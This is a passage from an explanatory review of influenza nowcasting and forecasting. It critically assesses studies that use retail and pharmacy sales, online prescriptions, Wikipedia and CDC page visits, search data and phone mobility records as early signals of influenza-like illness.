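The prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of these similarities. The setting γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Training weeks whose errors fall within the tolerance get no weight, and the remaining weeks are the "support vectors". If recent ILI and sales look like those of mid-January last year, the model predicts something close to what followed. The equation above only lists the inputs, because sales have no single coefficient and the effect of a rise in sales depends on the other inputs.

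This flexible method had little training data. Each model used only the previous season and the current one so far, or 52 weeks in the paper's example from April 2015. When the current inputs are unlike those of any training week, all the similarities are near zero and the prediction falls back to the constant. An unusually severe season is therefore hard for both the baseline and the sales models to predict. A plain linear autoregression might have been a stronger baseline, and the paper gives no results for a persistence baseline.

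### Errors at each horizon

The tests covered four seasons, from 2011–12 to 2014–15. The table shows each model's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). The values of h assume a two-week data gap.

| k | h | Latest sales data | Past ILI only | One product group | Five product groups | Five single products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 (hindcast) | Target week | 9.79 | 8.77 | 11.80 | 41.47 |
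| 2 | 0 (nowcast) | 1 week before target | 19.65 | 11.48 | 13.48 | 41.80 |
| 3 | 1 (forecast) | 2 weeks before target | 24.15 | 12.29 | 14.77 | 44.22 |
| 4 | 2 (forecast) | 3 weeks before target | 27.79 | 16.65 | 17.62 | 51.07 |

Adding one product group cut the error by 10 percent at k = 1, 42 percent at k = 2, 49 percent at k = 3 and 40 percent at k = 4. Adding five groups raised the error at k = 1 above the baseline's. The model in the last column used the five products most correlated with ILI, chosen one by one, and did far worse than past ILI alone at every horizon.

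The paper also compares the models by relative efficiency, which is the baseline's mean squared error divided by the sales model's. At k = 3, the RMSE was 1.81 for the baseline and 0.97 for the sales model with one product group, so the relative efficiency is (1.81 ÷ 0.97)² = 3.48. The published value is 3.47 because of rounding. Squaring the errors makes the gain look larger than the 46 percent cut in RMSE.

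| k | One product group (95% interval) | Five product groups (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 (0.48–1.40) | 1.11 (0.71–1.41) |
| 2 | 2.36 (1.22–3.09) | 2.57 (2.00–3.20) |
| 3 | 3.47 (1.15–4.74) | 3.13 (1.98–4.14) |
| 4 | 2.05 (0.97–2.52) | 1.74 (0.92–2.15) |

A value of 1 means the two models are equally accurate. The intervals are entirely above 1 at k = 2 and k = 3 but include 1 at k = 1 and k = 4. The paper calls the overall improvement highly significant, but this holds at only two of the four horizons.

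Even these intervals are rough. Errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, so the researchers resampled the errors in blocks averaging 14 weeks. The tests covered about 60 weeks in all (week 51 to week 13 of each season), enough for only about four blocks.

Miliou and colleagues broke the results down by season in an earlier version of the paper. Estimates using one product group had lower errors than the baseline in every season at k = 2, 3 and 4, but the size of the improvement varied widely. At k = 2, the error fell by 14 percent in 2012–13 and by 65 percent in 2014–15. At k = 1, the sales data raised the 2012–13 error from 8.12 to 10.26 percent.

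Sales helped least at k = 1, even though that was the only horizon with sales data from the target week. One reason is that the last ILI figure already predicts the next week's well. At longer horizons, sales data could help by filling in the week missing from the ILI data, leaving the model one week less to extrapolate.

The sales data must also have contained some information about later weeks. If they had supplied only the missing ILI figure, even exactly, the k = 3 forecast would have been a two-week extrapolation, for which the baseline's error was 19.65 percent. The model with sales had an error of 12.29 percent. At k = 4, its error was 16.65 percent, compared with 24.15 percent for the baseline's three-week extrapolation.

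### Illness or winter?

One possibility is that households change their shopping well before the ILI figures change. Another is that sales of seasonal products, such as winter vegetables, indicated the time of year. The baseline's only inputs were up to six weeks of ILI figures, so it couldn't account for influenza's usual decline after a certain point in the winter.

The products in the groups fit either explanation. Besides oranges, they included cabbage, fennel, mandarins, pears, potatoes, rice, red meat, tea, mineral water and tissues. Miliou and colleagues point out that many of these make a soup or a healthy snack for someone ill. They are also ordinary winter food. Dishwashing detergent appeared too, probably because people buy it often and the Apriori algorithm favours products that appear on many receipts.

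Using customers and receipts doesn't rule out a seasonal effect, because the first and fourth steps both select by correlation with a single winter's ILI curve. The result for single products is another reason for caution. That model used the combined sales of five products, a series much like a product group's, and according to the paper it was otherwise the same model, yet its error at k = 1 was four times the baseline's. Either that version left out past ILI, or one badly chosen series was enough to ruin the predictions. In the second case, accuracy depends heavily on which products the procedure selects, and four seasons provide only four selections to judge it by.

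A simple check would be to add the week of the year or the temperature to both the baseline and the sales model. If sales still cut the error by 40 percent or more, winter would no longer be a likely explanation for the improvement.

The researchers also compared shopping in one province with illness in the whole country, which adds uncertainty. They used national ILI figures because they considered regional ones unreliable, and they assumed that influenza spreads fairly evenly across Italy. If the epidemic reached Livorno a week before most of the country, sales there would rise before national ILI even if nobody shopped early.

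The study was also retrospective. Italian ILI figures change as late reports arrive, but the paper doesn't describe using the figures as first published. Because each test began in week 51, in mid-December, the results don't show whether sales can detect the start of a season.

The 2009 influenza pandemic had a summer wave and a winter wave, so it offers a way to separate influenza's effect on sales from winter's. Todd, Diggle and colleagues (2014), in *The spatiotemporal association of non-prescription retail sales with cases*, examined a British supermarket's loyalty-card sales during the pandemic. They divided each product's sales by sales of milk and bananas to adjust for changes in the number of shoppers. They then fitted a seasonal curve to the year before the pandemic and kept only the departures from it.

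After this adjustment, national sales of adult cold and flu remedies had a correlation of only 0.12 with estimated cases (95 percent interval −0.22 to 0.42). The correlation for children's remedies was 0.78 in the summer wave but 0.01 in the winter wave. Thermometer sales had the highest correlations, at 0.94 in summer and 0.80 in winter. However, they also followed Google searches for swine flu, so some buyers may have been worried rather than ill. Regional sales matched cases best with no time lag, so they gave no early warning. The adjustment was uncertain because the researchers had only one earlier year from which to estimate normal sales.

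Dolan, Goulding and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the value of integrating national longitudinal shopping data*, came closer to the check that the Italian study lacks. They used more than 2 billion transactions from a British high-street retailer to predict weekly deaths from all respiratory diseases in 314 English local authorities. The predictions were for 17 days after the last sales data. They compared two random forests (models that combine many decision trees). Both used the week of the year, the weather, and the age, housing and poverty of the local population, but only one also used sales of medicines for coughs, colds and sore throats.

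Adding sales data lowered the RMSE from 3.61 to 3.42 deaths, or 5 percent. To protect privacy, the death data listed every count below five as five, which hid much of the variation in small areas. In the 41 areas without altered counts, sales data lowered the November-to-February RMSE by 13 percent. Both models included the week and the temperature, so the season alone can't explain this gain.

However, neither model appears to have used recent death counts, so the sales data may have supplied information that was also available from the previous month's deaths. The Italian baseline included recent official figures but not the time of year, while the English one did the reverse. A sales signal would need to improve on a model that includes both.

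### Cold and cough medicines

Medicine sales in the Italian supermarkets rarely tracked ILI, so the product groups included no medicines. Miliou and colleagues suggest three reasons: ill people may go straight to a pharmacy, only the chain's largest stores sold medicines, and many households already have basic remedies at home. Pharmacy data avoid the first two problems.

*Medication Sales and Syndromic Surveillance, France* (Vergu, Grais and colleagues, 2006) used weekly sales data from about half of all French pharmacies to forecast national ILI. The model combined sales of 14 classes of drugs with a smooth yearly cycle and, if needed, past ILI. In the weeks before and during the 2003–04 epidemic, its forecasts three weeks ahead had a correlation of 0.85 with national ILI, compared with 0.74 for the existing French method, which was based on similar periods in past seasons. At one week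 ahead, both methods had a correlation of 0.96.

These results cover one season, and the two methods differ in more than their use of sales, so comparing them doesn't show how much the sales data contributed. The model also overestimated the size of the epidemic, an error that correlation doesn't measure. Some of the drugs were antibiotics and other prescription medicines, which people usually buy after seeing a doctor. The sales data took 7 to 10 days to check, so a "one week ahead" estimate could be made only after its target week had ended.

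A much longer record comes from South Africa. Makunyane, Sweijd and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of Over‐The‐Counter Medication to Track Influenza Season Timing*, compared a national pharmacy chain's sales of 319 cold and cough products with laboratory-confirmed influenza, nationally and in three provinces. The data covered ten seasons, from 2012 to 2019 and in 2022 and 2023.

They smoothed the sales and influenza series with a seven-week average and found the time shift with the highest correlation in each season. Nationally, sales led in seven of the ten seasons, by an average of 2.6 weeks, and the average peak correlation was 0.81. In the provinces, sales led in six to eight seasons, by 2.1 to 2.6 weeks. These averages include only the seasons in which sales led. Counting the other three seasons as a lead of zero would reduce the national average to 1.8 weeks.

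The smoothing limits what we can conclude about early warning. Each weekly average included data from the three weeks before and the three weeks after, so nobody could have calculated it in real time. Smoothing also makes two winter curves look more alike.

The researchers repeated the analysis on differenced data, replacing each week's value with the change since the week before, to reduce the correlation that arises merely because both series are high in winter. Changes in sales still came first in seven seasons nationally, eight in Gauteng, six in the Western Cape and five in KwaZulu-Natal. The relation was much weaker, however, with average peak correlations falling to between 0.42 and 0.50. Even these correlations overstate the relation, because each is the highest among a range of time shifts, and the highest of many is usually above zero even for unrelated series.

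Sales data didn't improve forecasts when Makunyane and colleagues predicted weekly influenza detections one to five weeks beyond the latest data, using recent influenza data alone, sales alone, or both. Nationally, the model with influenza data alone had an RMSE of 11.9 detections at one week and 24.8 at five weeks. Adding sales raised the error at most horizons nationally, in Gauteng and in the Western Cape, and made little difference in KwaZulu-Natal.

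The study also reports that persistence was significantly more accurate than several of the models and never significantly less accurate. This comparison is hard to trust because the reported national RMSE for persistence at one week is 0.47, which is 25 times smaller than the influenza model's. A gap that large isn't plausible, so the two figures are probably on different scales. The comparison between the influenza models with and without sales doesn't have this problem.

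Sales data were more useful for identifying weeks with a lot of influenza, defined as weeks that would fall in the top quarter of the training data. Each model was scored by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher prediction to a random high week than to a random other week. Random guessing would score 0.5. Nationally, the model using influenza and sales data kept an AUC of at least 0.8 up to five weeks ahead, compared with three weeks for the model using influenza data alone. Adding sales data also gained two weeks in Gauteng and the Western Cape.

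The pharmacy chain's growth may explain why sales data improved the ranking of weeks but not the predicted numbers. The chain had 123 in-store pharmacies in 2012 and 781 by early 2025. The test data came almost entirely from 2022 and 2023, when the chain had more shops and so sold more for the same amount of illness. That could push the predictions too high while leaving the busiest weeks in roughly the right order. Sales may also have improved the ranking by indicating the time of year, which the influenza model didn't include. Medicine sales that rise every autumn would show that the influenza season was near.

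Medicine sales do not always give a two-to-three-week lead. *Monitoring OTC drug sales for early detection of respiratory infectious disease outbreaks* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that sales in the Chinese city of Pinghu peaked at almost the same time as respiratory cases at a local hospital.

Sales data also produce many false alarms. *Performance of drug sales and primary care encounters data for early detection* describes a test in 510 regions of Brazil from late 2022 to 2024. Sales of cold and flu medicines signalled 64 percent of the surges in respiratory hospital admissions one to three weeks ahead, and another 6 percent as they happened. But they also gave a warning in 51 percent of the periods without a surge. Random alarms raised just as often would have caught about half of the surges. Primary care visits detected slightly fewer surges than sales did and gave slightly fewer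 false alarms.

A study from Pittsburgh shows why cold medicine is such a weak sign of influenza. Ye, Espino and colleagues (2026), in *Using Over-the-Counter Retail Medication Sales to Detect and Track Influenza-Like Illnesses*, used daily sales from 270 stores in seven categories of health products. They estimated that cough and cold products made up 79 percent of purchases prompted by ILI and 70 percent of the other purchases. If 5 percent of all purchases are due to ILI, the probability for a purchase of cough medicine is

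(0.05 × 0.792) ÷ (0.05 × 0.792 + 0.95 × 0.695) = 0.057

The purchase therefore raises the probability only from 5 to 5.7 percent. Thousands of purchases together are still informative, and the resulting ILI estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with emergency department counts. The estimates also rose before confirmed COVID-19 cases did in March 2020. Scarce testing may have delayed the case counts, but people were also buying supplies because of the news, so the rise may not have come from infections.

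### Antiviral prescriptions in Jiangxi

Antiviral drugs such as oseltamivir are much more specific to influenza than cough medicine. In China, people can consult a doctor online, get a prescription and have the drug delivered. *Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used data from one such service, Meituan Healthcare, to count how many people per 100,000 residents bought influenza antivirals each day from 2022 to 2024. Because a doctor has to approve each purchase, these data come from patient care and are closer to a diagnosis than ordinary sales data, so they aren't strictly a proxy signal.

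The researchers removed weekly and yearly cycles from the prescription and influenza series. They then fitted a model that predicted prescriptions from their own past, applied the same filter to influenza cases, and correlated what was left. This procedure, called prewhitening, is a stricter version of differencing. The correlation peaked at only 0.19, when prescriptions led cases by 14 days, so prescriptions explained about 4 percent of the remaining variation in cases. Searches on Baidu, China's main search engine, had a peak correlation of 0.21 but trailed cases by a day.

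A two-week lead is surprising. *Drug sales data analysis for outbreak detection of infectious diseases* (Pivette, Mueller and colleagues, 2014), a review of earlier research, found that prescription sales closely followed clinical reports but did not run ahead of them, as expected if people see a doctor first. Chinese doctors must report influenza within 24 hours of diagnosis, so reporting delays can't explain a two-week lead. The online buyers may have belonged to groups that influenza reached earlier, but the data can't confirm this.

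The researchers trained several forecasting models on data from 2022 and 2023 and tested them on 2024, at horizons of 1 to 14 days. Case reports arrived within a day, so nearly all of these forecasts were for future days. At one day ahead, persistence already had an R² of 0.948, and the other models ranged from 0.925 to 0.961. The design also limited what prescriptions could add at short horizons, because every model used prescriptions from exactly 14 days before the target day. A forecast for tomorrow therefore ignored the most recent 13 days of prescription data.

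The differences were larger at 14 days. SARIMA in the table is an ARIMA model with a repeating seasonal pattern, and LASSO is the penalised regression that ARGO also uses.

| Model | Inputs | R² at 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | Past cases | 0.458 |
| SARIMA | Past cases, prescriptions | 0.510 |
| LASSO | Past cases | 0.487 |
| LASSO | Past cases, prescriptions, searches, temperature | 0.499 |
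| LASSO | The same, plus nitrogen dioxide | 0.551 |

Adding prescription data cut SARIMA's RMSE by about 5 percent. The full set of inputs cut LASSO's RMSE by 6 percent, but about four fifths of its gain in R² depended on nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant. Nitrogen dioxide had not passed the researchers' statistical test for choosing inputs, but they included it because earlier studies had linked it to influenza. The difference was smaller between the best model with prescriptions alone and the best model without any outside data, which had RMSEs of 0.318 and 0.325 cases per 100,000 at 14 days. Outside data generally made three other models worse.

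All these results come from one test year in one province. The training years also included the end of China's strict COVID-19 controls, when influenza and the use of online doctors were changing quickly. A model trained on such a period may predict more influenza when only the delivery service has grown. Similarly, the growing number of South African pharmacies could have raised sales without more illness.

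## Web page visits, and how much a nowcast improves a forecast

People who search for influenza often open a page about it, and the website counts these visits. Researchers have used visits to Wikipedia articles and to CDC's influenza pages much as they use searches. Most of these models estimate influenza only up to the current week, but hospitals also need forecasts. Several studies have therefore measured how much a forecast improves when a nowcast fills in the week missing from the official data.

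### Counts of page visits

Wikipedia offers free hourly visit counts for every article, going back to December 2007. Anyone can rebuild a model from the same data, which was never possible with Google Flu Trends. *A general method for estimating the prevalence of influenza-like-symptoms with Wikipedia data* (De Toni, Consonni and Montresor, 2021) used two versions of the counts. The older version included visits by automated programs and left out visits from mobile devices. The version that replaced it in 2016 leaves out automated visits and includes mobile ones.

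Location is a bigger problem, because for years Wikipedia released visits by language but not by country. *Wikipedia Usage Estimates Prevalence of Influenza-Like Illness in the United States* (McIver and Brownstein, 2014) put the US share of visits to English Wikipedia at only 41 percent. The problem is smaller for Italian Wikipedia, where 87 percent of visits come from Italy. *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a workaround, which is to multiply an article's visits by each country's share of all visits to that language edition. This assumes that readers everywhere are equally interested in the article, which is doubtful for influenza because Australia's flu season falls in the northern summer.

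The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published daily counts of page visits by country since June 2023, with figures going back to July 2015. To protect readers' privacy, in the current data it counts at most ten different pages per device per day, adds random noise to each total and removes low totals (Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues, 2023, *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees*). The cutoff in files from May 2024 was 90 visits per article, country and day, according to *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), a study of people who use these data. Counts for less popular influenza articles can therefore be missing in small countries, and there are still no counts for US states.

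CDC records the time of each visit to its website and the state, and sometimes the city, it came from. These visitors chose a public health website, so fewer of the visits may be irrelevant.

News affects both sources. From 2007 to 2013, daily visits to Wikipedia's "Influenza" article varied more than a hundredfold, from about 3,000 to 334,000, while weekly ILI varied about sixteenfold. News probably accounts for much of the difference, though daily counts also tend to vary more than weekly ones.

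### Wikipedia models

McIver and Brownstein chose 32 Wikipedia articles by hand, such as "Fever" and "Oseltamivir". They included Wikipedia's main page to adjust for overall traffic, and the article on Europe's disease agency to adjust for readers outside the United States. They combined these counts with terms for the month and year in a Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of expected ILI.

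Over 294 weeks, the Wikipedia model's mean absolute error was 0.27 percentage points, compared with 0.42 for Google Flu Trends. The Wikipedia model found the exact peak week in three of six seasons, and Google Flu Trends in two. The comparison favours the Wikipedia model because the researchers fitted it to the same weeks it estimated, whereas Google had fixed its models before most of those weeks. Google Flu Trends also had a poor record, which made it easier to outperform. The Wikipedia model's year terms are a problem for real-time use, since nobody can estimate the term for a new year until official figures for that year arrive.

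De Toni and colleagues chose articles automatically by following links to and from each language's "Influenza" page. They tested their models on four seasons in Italy, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. In Germany, one model had a correlation of 0.97 with official figures and an R² of 0.92. In Belgium, the same type of model had a correlation of 0.89 but an R² of only 0.40, so its curve had roughly the right shape but the wrong size. Some of the selected pages, like Google's basketball searches, had no obvious connection to flu. The five most heavily weighted pages in one Dutch model included those on the 1970s and on basal-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer.

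### Visits to CDC's influenza pages

*Nowcasting Influenza Incidence with CDC Web Traffic Data* (Caldwell, Fairchild and Del Valle, 2019) tested visits to ten CDC pages on subjects such as symptoms, treatment and vaccines. One page was FluView, where CDC publishes its influenza figures. The paper used ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Each model related visits to ILI in the same week or the following one, for the nation, its nine census divisions or eight states.

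The first four rows of the table show the best national model for each season. The state rows show the best result among the eight states when the researchers used all ten pages without a time shift.

| Area | Pages | Season | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FluView, symptoms, treatment | 2012–13 | 0.91 |
| United States | FluView | 2013–14 | 0.80 |
| United States | Antivirals, prevention | 2014–15 | 0.78 |
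| United States | Symptoms | 2015–16 | 0.89 |
| United States | All ten | 2012–13 and 2013–14 together | 0.06 |
| United States | All ten | 2013–14 and 2014–15 together | 0.24 |
| United States | All ten | 2014–15 and 2015–16 together | 0.25 |
| Wisconsin | All ten | 2013–14 | 0.19 |
| Missouri | All ten | 2014–15 | 0.32 |

Each census division had a good fit in at least one season, and the divisions' best r² values ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. The states' best values ranged from 0.66 in Maine to about 0.92 in Texas. All of these fits are in-sample, and each is the best of many combinations of pages, seasons and time shifts.

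The successes look weaker still because five of the nine divisions and six of the eight states had their best fit in 2012–13, when the data cover only half the season. The visit counts start on 1 January 2013, after national ILI had peaked, so a model for that season mostly had to match a decline.

Caldwell and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failures. Someone who reads about influenza one winter may not look it up again the next, and people who visit CDC's site may not be typical. Immunity to similar strains can carry over from one season to another. They had no ILI figures outside the influenza season for any state except Texas.

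Their method is probably another reason. They added the visits to several pages into one total, so a model for two seasons had a single slope. If 1,000 visits corresponded to one percentage point of ILI in the first winter and 3,000 did in the second, no single line could fit both winters.

Two of the ten series also switched pages, so they measured interest in different subjects in different years. The "vaccine" series switched in 2014 from a general vaccination page to one about cell-based vaccines. The "treatment" series began with a page on H3N2v, a variant virus from pigs, and switched to one on antiviral drugs in October 2013.

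The paper concludes that a one-week shift worked best overall, but the four best national models used no shift. There was therefore little sign that national visits changed before ILI did. The visits could support a nowcast at the end of a week or a hindcast soon afterwards.

### How a nowcast enters a forecasting model

A forecasting model can already predict the week with no official figure from earlier weeks. A nowcast is a second estimate of the same number. If the errors of the two estimates are independent, the best weight for the nowcast is

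weight = model variance ÷ (model variance + nowcast variance)

where the variance is the square of the typical error. Suppose the model predicts ILI of 3.0 percent, the nowcast is 3.6 percent, and each is typically wrong by 0.5 percentage points. The weight is one half, the combined estimate is 3.3 percent, and its typical error falls to 0.35 points.

If the modeller instead enters the nowcast as though its typical error were 0.1 points, its weight rises to 0.96. The estimate becomes 3.58 percent, with a modelled uncertainty of only about 0.1 points. To avoid this overconfidence, Beesley and colleagues recommend drawing many plausible values for the uncertain week, running the forecasting model on each and combining the results.

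An error in the nowcast also affects the forecasts for later weeks. In the next invented example, true ILI is 3.0 percent in the current week and grows by 10 percent a week. The last published figure, for the week before, was 2.73 percent. The nowcast is 3.3 percent, which is 10 percent too high.

| Weeks after the nowcast | True ILI (%) | Forecast with the correct growth rate (%) | Forecast with growth estimated from the nowcast (%) |
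|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| 1 | 3.30 | 3.63 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 3.63 | 3.99 | 4.83 |
| 3 | 3.99 | 4.39 | 5.85 |
| 4 | 4.39 | 4.83 | 7.07 |

With the correct growth rate, the forecast stays 10 percent too high. If the model calculates growth from the last published figure and the nowcast, it gets 21 percent a week, and the forecast is 61 percent too high after four weeks. Most real models use more than two weeks of data to estimate growth, so their errors would usually fall between these two figures.

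Even with a perfect nowcast, a forecaster wouldn't know how fast influenza will spread next week. Suppose the starting value has a typical error of 10 percent and the weekly growth rate has a typical error of 10 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the forecast's typical error m weeks ahead is roughly √(10² + (10m)²) percent.

| Weeks after the nowcast | Typical error with an imperfect nowcast | With a perfect nowcast | Reduction |
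|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 10% | 29% |
| 2 | 22% | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 32% | 30% | 5% |
| 4 | 41% | 40% | 3% |

The uncertainty in growth builds up each week, while the error in the starting value stays the same size. A better nowcast reduces the starting error, and it can help more if the model also uses it to improve its estimate of growth.

### Adding nowcasts to a strong forecasting model

Osthus and colleagues measured these effects in a model that already forecast well without internet data. Their Dynamic Bayesian Model combines a compartmental model, which divides people into groups such as susceptible and infectious, with a statistical part that allows for differences between real seasons and the compartmental model. In an earlier comparison, its national forecasts scored better than every FluSight entry for 2015–16 and 2016–17.

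They ran three versions, identical except for how they treated the first week without official data (k = 1):

- The first left the week empty.
- The second filled it with a nowcast from Google searches.
- The third filled it with the final ILI figure, which no forecaster could have had at the time.

The third version shows the most that any nowcast could have added to this model.

For the search-based nowcast, the researchers converted the titles of the 573 Wikipedia articles linked from "Influenza" into search queries. They then estimated ILI from the search volumes using Lasso, the same type of penalised regression as in ARGO, but unlike ARGO they did not include past ILI values as inputs. On average, 17 queries had nonzero coefficients. The RMSE averaged 0.52 percentage points and ranged from 0.19 to 1.38 across the 55 combinations of region and season.

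The forecasting model treated the nowcast like a newly published official figure. To allow for revisions, it blended each figure with its own estimate, giving that estimate a weight of (0.75 ÷ n)², where n is the number of weeks since publication. The weight was 56 percent at one week, 14 percent at two weeks and 6 percent at three.

The test covered the nation and ten regions over five seasons, with 25 weekly forecasts per season, for a total of 1,375 sets of forecasts per version. Each set used the ILI figures as they stood on its forecast date. The seven targets were ILI at k = 1 to 4, the week the season began, the peak week and the peak height. The score, called forecast skill, is roughly the typical probability that a forecast assigned to the correct answer, where answers within half a percentage point for ILI or one week for timing count as correct.

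Average skill was 0.368 without a nowcast, 0.402 with the search-based one and 0.442 with the perfect one. The search-based nowcast achieved a little under half of the possible gain. Its gain of 0.034 was about as large as the gap between first and seventh place among the 30 models in FluSight's 2016–17 season.

The benefit was largest at k = 1, the week that the nowcast estimates directly, and shrank steadily from k = 2 to k = 4. Even a perfect nowcast only slightly improved forecasts of the season's start and peak. Forecasts with the perfect nowcast still fell short of full skill at k = 1 because the model continued to allow for revisions.

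Search-based nowcasts raised average forecast skill in every region and season, but the gain was small in some, including 2012–13 and 2015–16. In December and early January, when ILI tends to rise fastest and hospitals preparing for the winter peak most need help, short-term forecasts could be worse with the search-based nowcasts than without them. Perfect nowcasts improved these forecasts throughout the season, so the search-based nowcasts were probably misleading in those weeks.

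The upper limit of 0.442 applies to this model with one missing week. Osthus and colleagues expect that filling two weeks would help more, and FluSight forecasters in those years often had two to fill. The limit also applies only if a proxy supplies nothing more than an estimate of the missing week. Sales or search data that contained information about later weeks could, in principle, add more.

### Earlier data or better data?

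Wikipedia visits could improve a forecast because they are available sooner than official figures, or because they measure influenza in a way that those figures don't. In *Use of daily Internet search query data improves real-time projections*, Zimmer, Leuba and colleagues (2018) separated these effects with a transmission model and seven seasons of data. They estimated weekly ILI from visits to five articles and the previous week's official figure.

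First they replaced the official figures with the Wikipedia estimates for the same weeks. The forecasts were about as good as before, though worse at k = 1. Then they added the estimate for the week with no official figure. This improved the forecasts at all four horizons, most clearly at k = 1 and 2 and less at k = 4. The gain therefore came from having an estimate a week sooner. The study used final ILI figures, so it didn't test whether Wikipedia also helps when the latest official figures are incomplete.

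Daily visit counts improved the forecasts further, mainly at longer horizons. Compared with weekly counts, they narrowed the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile by 0.24 percentage points of ILI at k = 2, 0.76 at k = 3 and 1.64 at k = 4. The narrower ranges still contained more than 90 percent of outcomes. Daily data also narrowed the model's estimate of how many people each infected person infects. This fits the invented example, where the growth rate accounts for most of the error after a few weeks. At k = 2, however, daily data improved the forecast score in only three of the seven seasons.

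### A backcast, a nowcast and a forecast of hospital admissions

In *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends*, Kandula, Pei and Shaman (2019) of Columbia University forecast US influenza hospital admission rates per 100,000 people for five age groups and the whole population. Their data came from a network of about 250 hospitals, whose first figures were often far too low. For adults aged 18 to 49, the first figure for one week in the 2013–14 season was 1.1. Revisions raised it to 1.9 a week later, 2.2 the week after that, and eventually 2.4.

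The researchers first made a backcast, their term for a hindcast of a week that already has a provisional figure. They used a random forest to estimate that week's final rate from the provisional rates for all age groups and the number of weeks that had passed since. They then replaced the two most recent official rates with these estimates.

The second step estimated the admission rate for the first week with no official rate. The paper calls this hindcast a nowcast. Another random forest combined the volumes of 280 search terms with an ARIMA prediction from past admission rates.

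The third step was the forecast itself, from a transmission model in which drier air helps influenza spread:

1. Start 300 simulated epidemics in early October, each with different assumptions about immunity and transmission.
2. Run them to the first weekly admission rate and move each one towards that rate. A method called an ensemble Kalman filter also adjusts quantities that nobody observes, such as the number of susceptible people.
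3. Repeat this for every later week, including the backcast weeks and the nowcast week.
4. Let the simulations run on without further correction. Their average is the forecast, and their spread shows its uncertainty.

The next table gives the results for 2014–15 to 2016–17. The log score is the average logarithm of the probability given to values within 10 percent of the outcome, so scores nearer zero are better. The error is the average distance from the outcome, as a percentage of the outcome.

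| k | Log score, official rates only | With backcast | With backcast and nowcast | Error, official rates only | With backcast | With backcast and nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.73 | −2.33 | −2.13 | 51% | 45% | 41% |
| 2 | −2.89 | −2.57 | −1.64 | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| 3 | −2.99 | −2.74 | −2.78 | 71% | 69% | 55% |
| 4 | −3.10 | −2.90 | −2.87 | 82% | 80% | 65% |

Across these horizons and the two peak targets, the average log score was −2.62 with official rates only, −2.36 with the backcast added, and −2.17 with both the backcast and the nowcast. The backcast improved the score by 0.26, which corresponds to an increase of about 30 percent in the typical probability given to the right answer. The nowcast improved it by another 0.19, a further increase of about 21 percent in that probability.

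About four fifths of the nowcast's gain came from k = 2 alone, where the score is surprisingly good, even better than at k = 1. Kandula and colleagues suggest that this is because the k = 1 estimate is the nowcast itself, while the transmission model produces the later ones. That doesn't explain the sharp drop at k = 3, where adding the nowcast slightly lowered the score.

The pattern was different for percentage errors, which the nowcast reduced by about a fifth at k = 2, 3 and 4. The filter may have used the extra week to correct its estimate of growth. Percentage errors can also be very large when few people are in hospital, so better forecasts in quiet weeks could account for much of the reduction.

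| Age group | Log-score gain from the backcast | Further gain from the nowcast |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 5–17 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 18–49 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 50–64 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 65 and over | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| All ages | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The backcast contributed more than the nowcast in every age group except people aged 65 and over, who have the highest admission rates and had the worst forecasts. Google's data aren't divided by age, so the search volumes were the same for every group, and the nowcast's large gain in the oldest group doesn't show that older people's searches were especially informative.

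The nowcast's benefit also varied by season, adding 0.04 to the log score in 2014–15, 0.14 in 2015–16 and 0.38 in 2016–17. When the researchers also replaced one or two of the backcasts with search-based estimates, the average score fell slightly, to −2.21 and −2.26 respectively. A corrected official figure was therefore a little more useful than a search-based estimate for the same week.

Each season's models used the admission rates available at the time, but they also trained on later seasons, which a real forecaster couldn't have done. Real-time forecasts for 2017–18 had similar scores, which is somewhat reassuring. It's unclear how much the searches contributed, because the nowcast also included the ARIMA prediction and the researchers didn't test a version with that prediction alone.

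## Mobility data

A drop in movement can be a sign of illness, because ill people stay at home. Mobility data can also help forecasters predict where influenza will rise next, because they record who travels where.

### Movement as a sign of illness

The Mobile Territorial Lab, a long-running study of parents in the Italian province of Trento, gave its participants smartphones that recorded their location. For a month from 20 February 2013, near the peak of that winter's influenza season, 70 of them also answered eight yes-or-no questions every evening about fever, cough, sore throat, headache and other symptoms. Many had gaps in their data, so the researchers could use data from only 29.

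The study used location records to identify where each person stopped and to calculate measures such as the distance travelled, the number of different places visited, the farthest distance from home, and how evenly the person's visits were spread across those places. A classifier then predicted from up to three days of these measures whether the person would report at least one symptom on a later day. The number and variety of places visited were among the most useful measures.

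One day ahead, the best model had a precision of 0.74 (the share of its positive predictions that were right), a recall of 0.87 (the share of symptom days it caught) and an AUC of 0.62. Two days ahead, these fell to 0.72, 0.84 and 0.57. The AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, is the most informative of the three. Precision and recall can both be high simply because a model predicts symptoms most of the time and symptoms are common in the data. The researchers had made symptoms more common by removing some symptom-free days to balance the two groups.

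The two-day lead doesn't necessarily mean that movement changed before symptoms began, because the model predicted whether symptoms would be present, not whether they would start. Someone with a cough on Friday may well have had it on Wednesday, so the change in movement could have followed the first symptoms. A fair baseline would have assumed that each person's symptoms stay the same as today's, but the study doesn't report one. Parents may also stay at home because a child is ill.

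Better evidence that illness changes movement comes from Iceland. In *Cell-phone traces reveal infection-associated behavioral change*, Vigfusson, Karlsson and colleagues (2021) linked a phone company's billing records to doctors' diagnoses of ILI during the 2009 pandemic. They matched each of the 1,434 diagnosed people who had enough data with an undiagnosed person whose phone used the same tower at night. They then measured how far each person departed from their routine for that weekday, based on the previous ten weeks.

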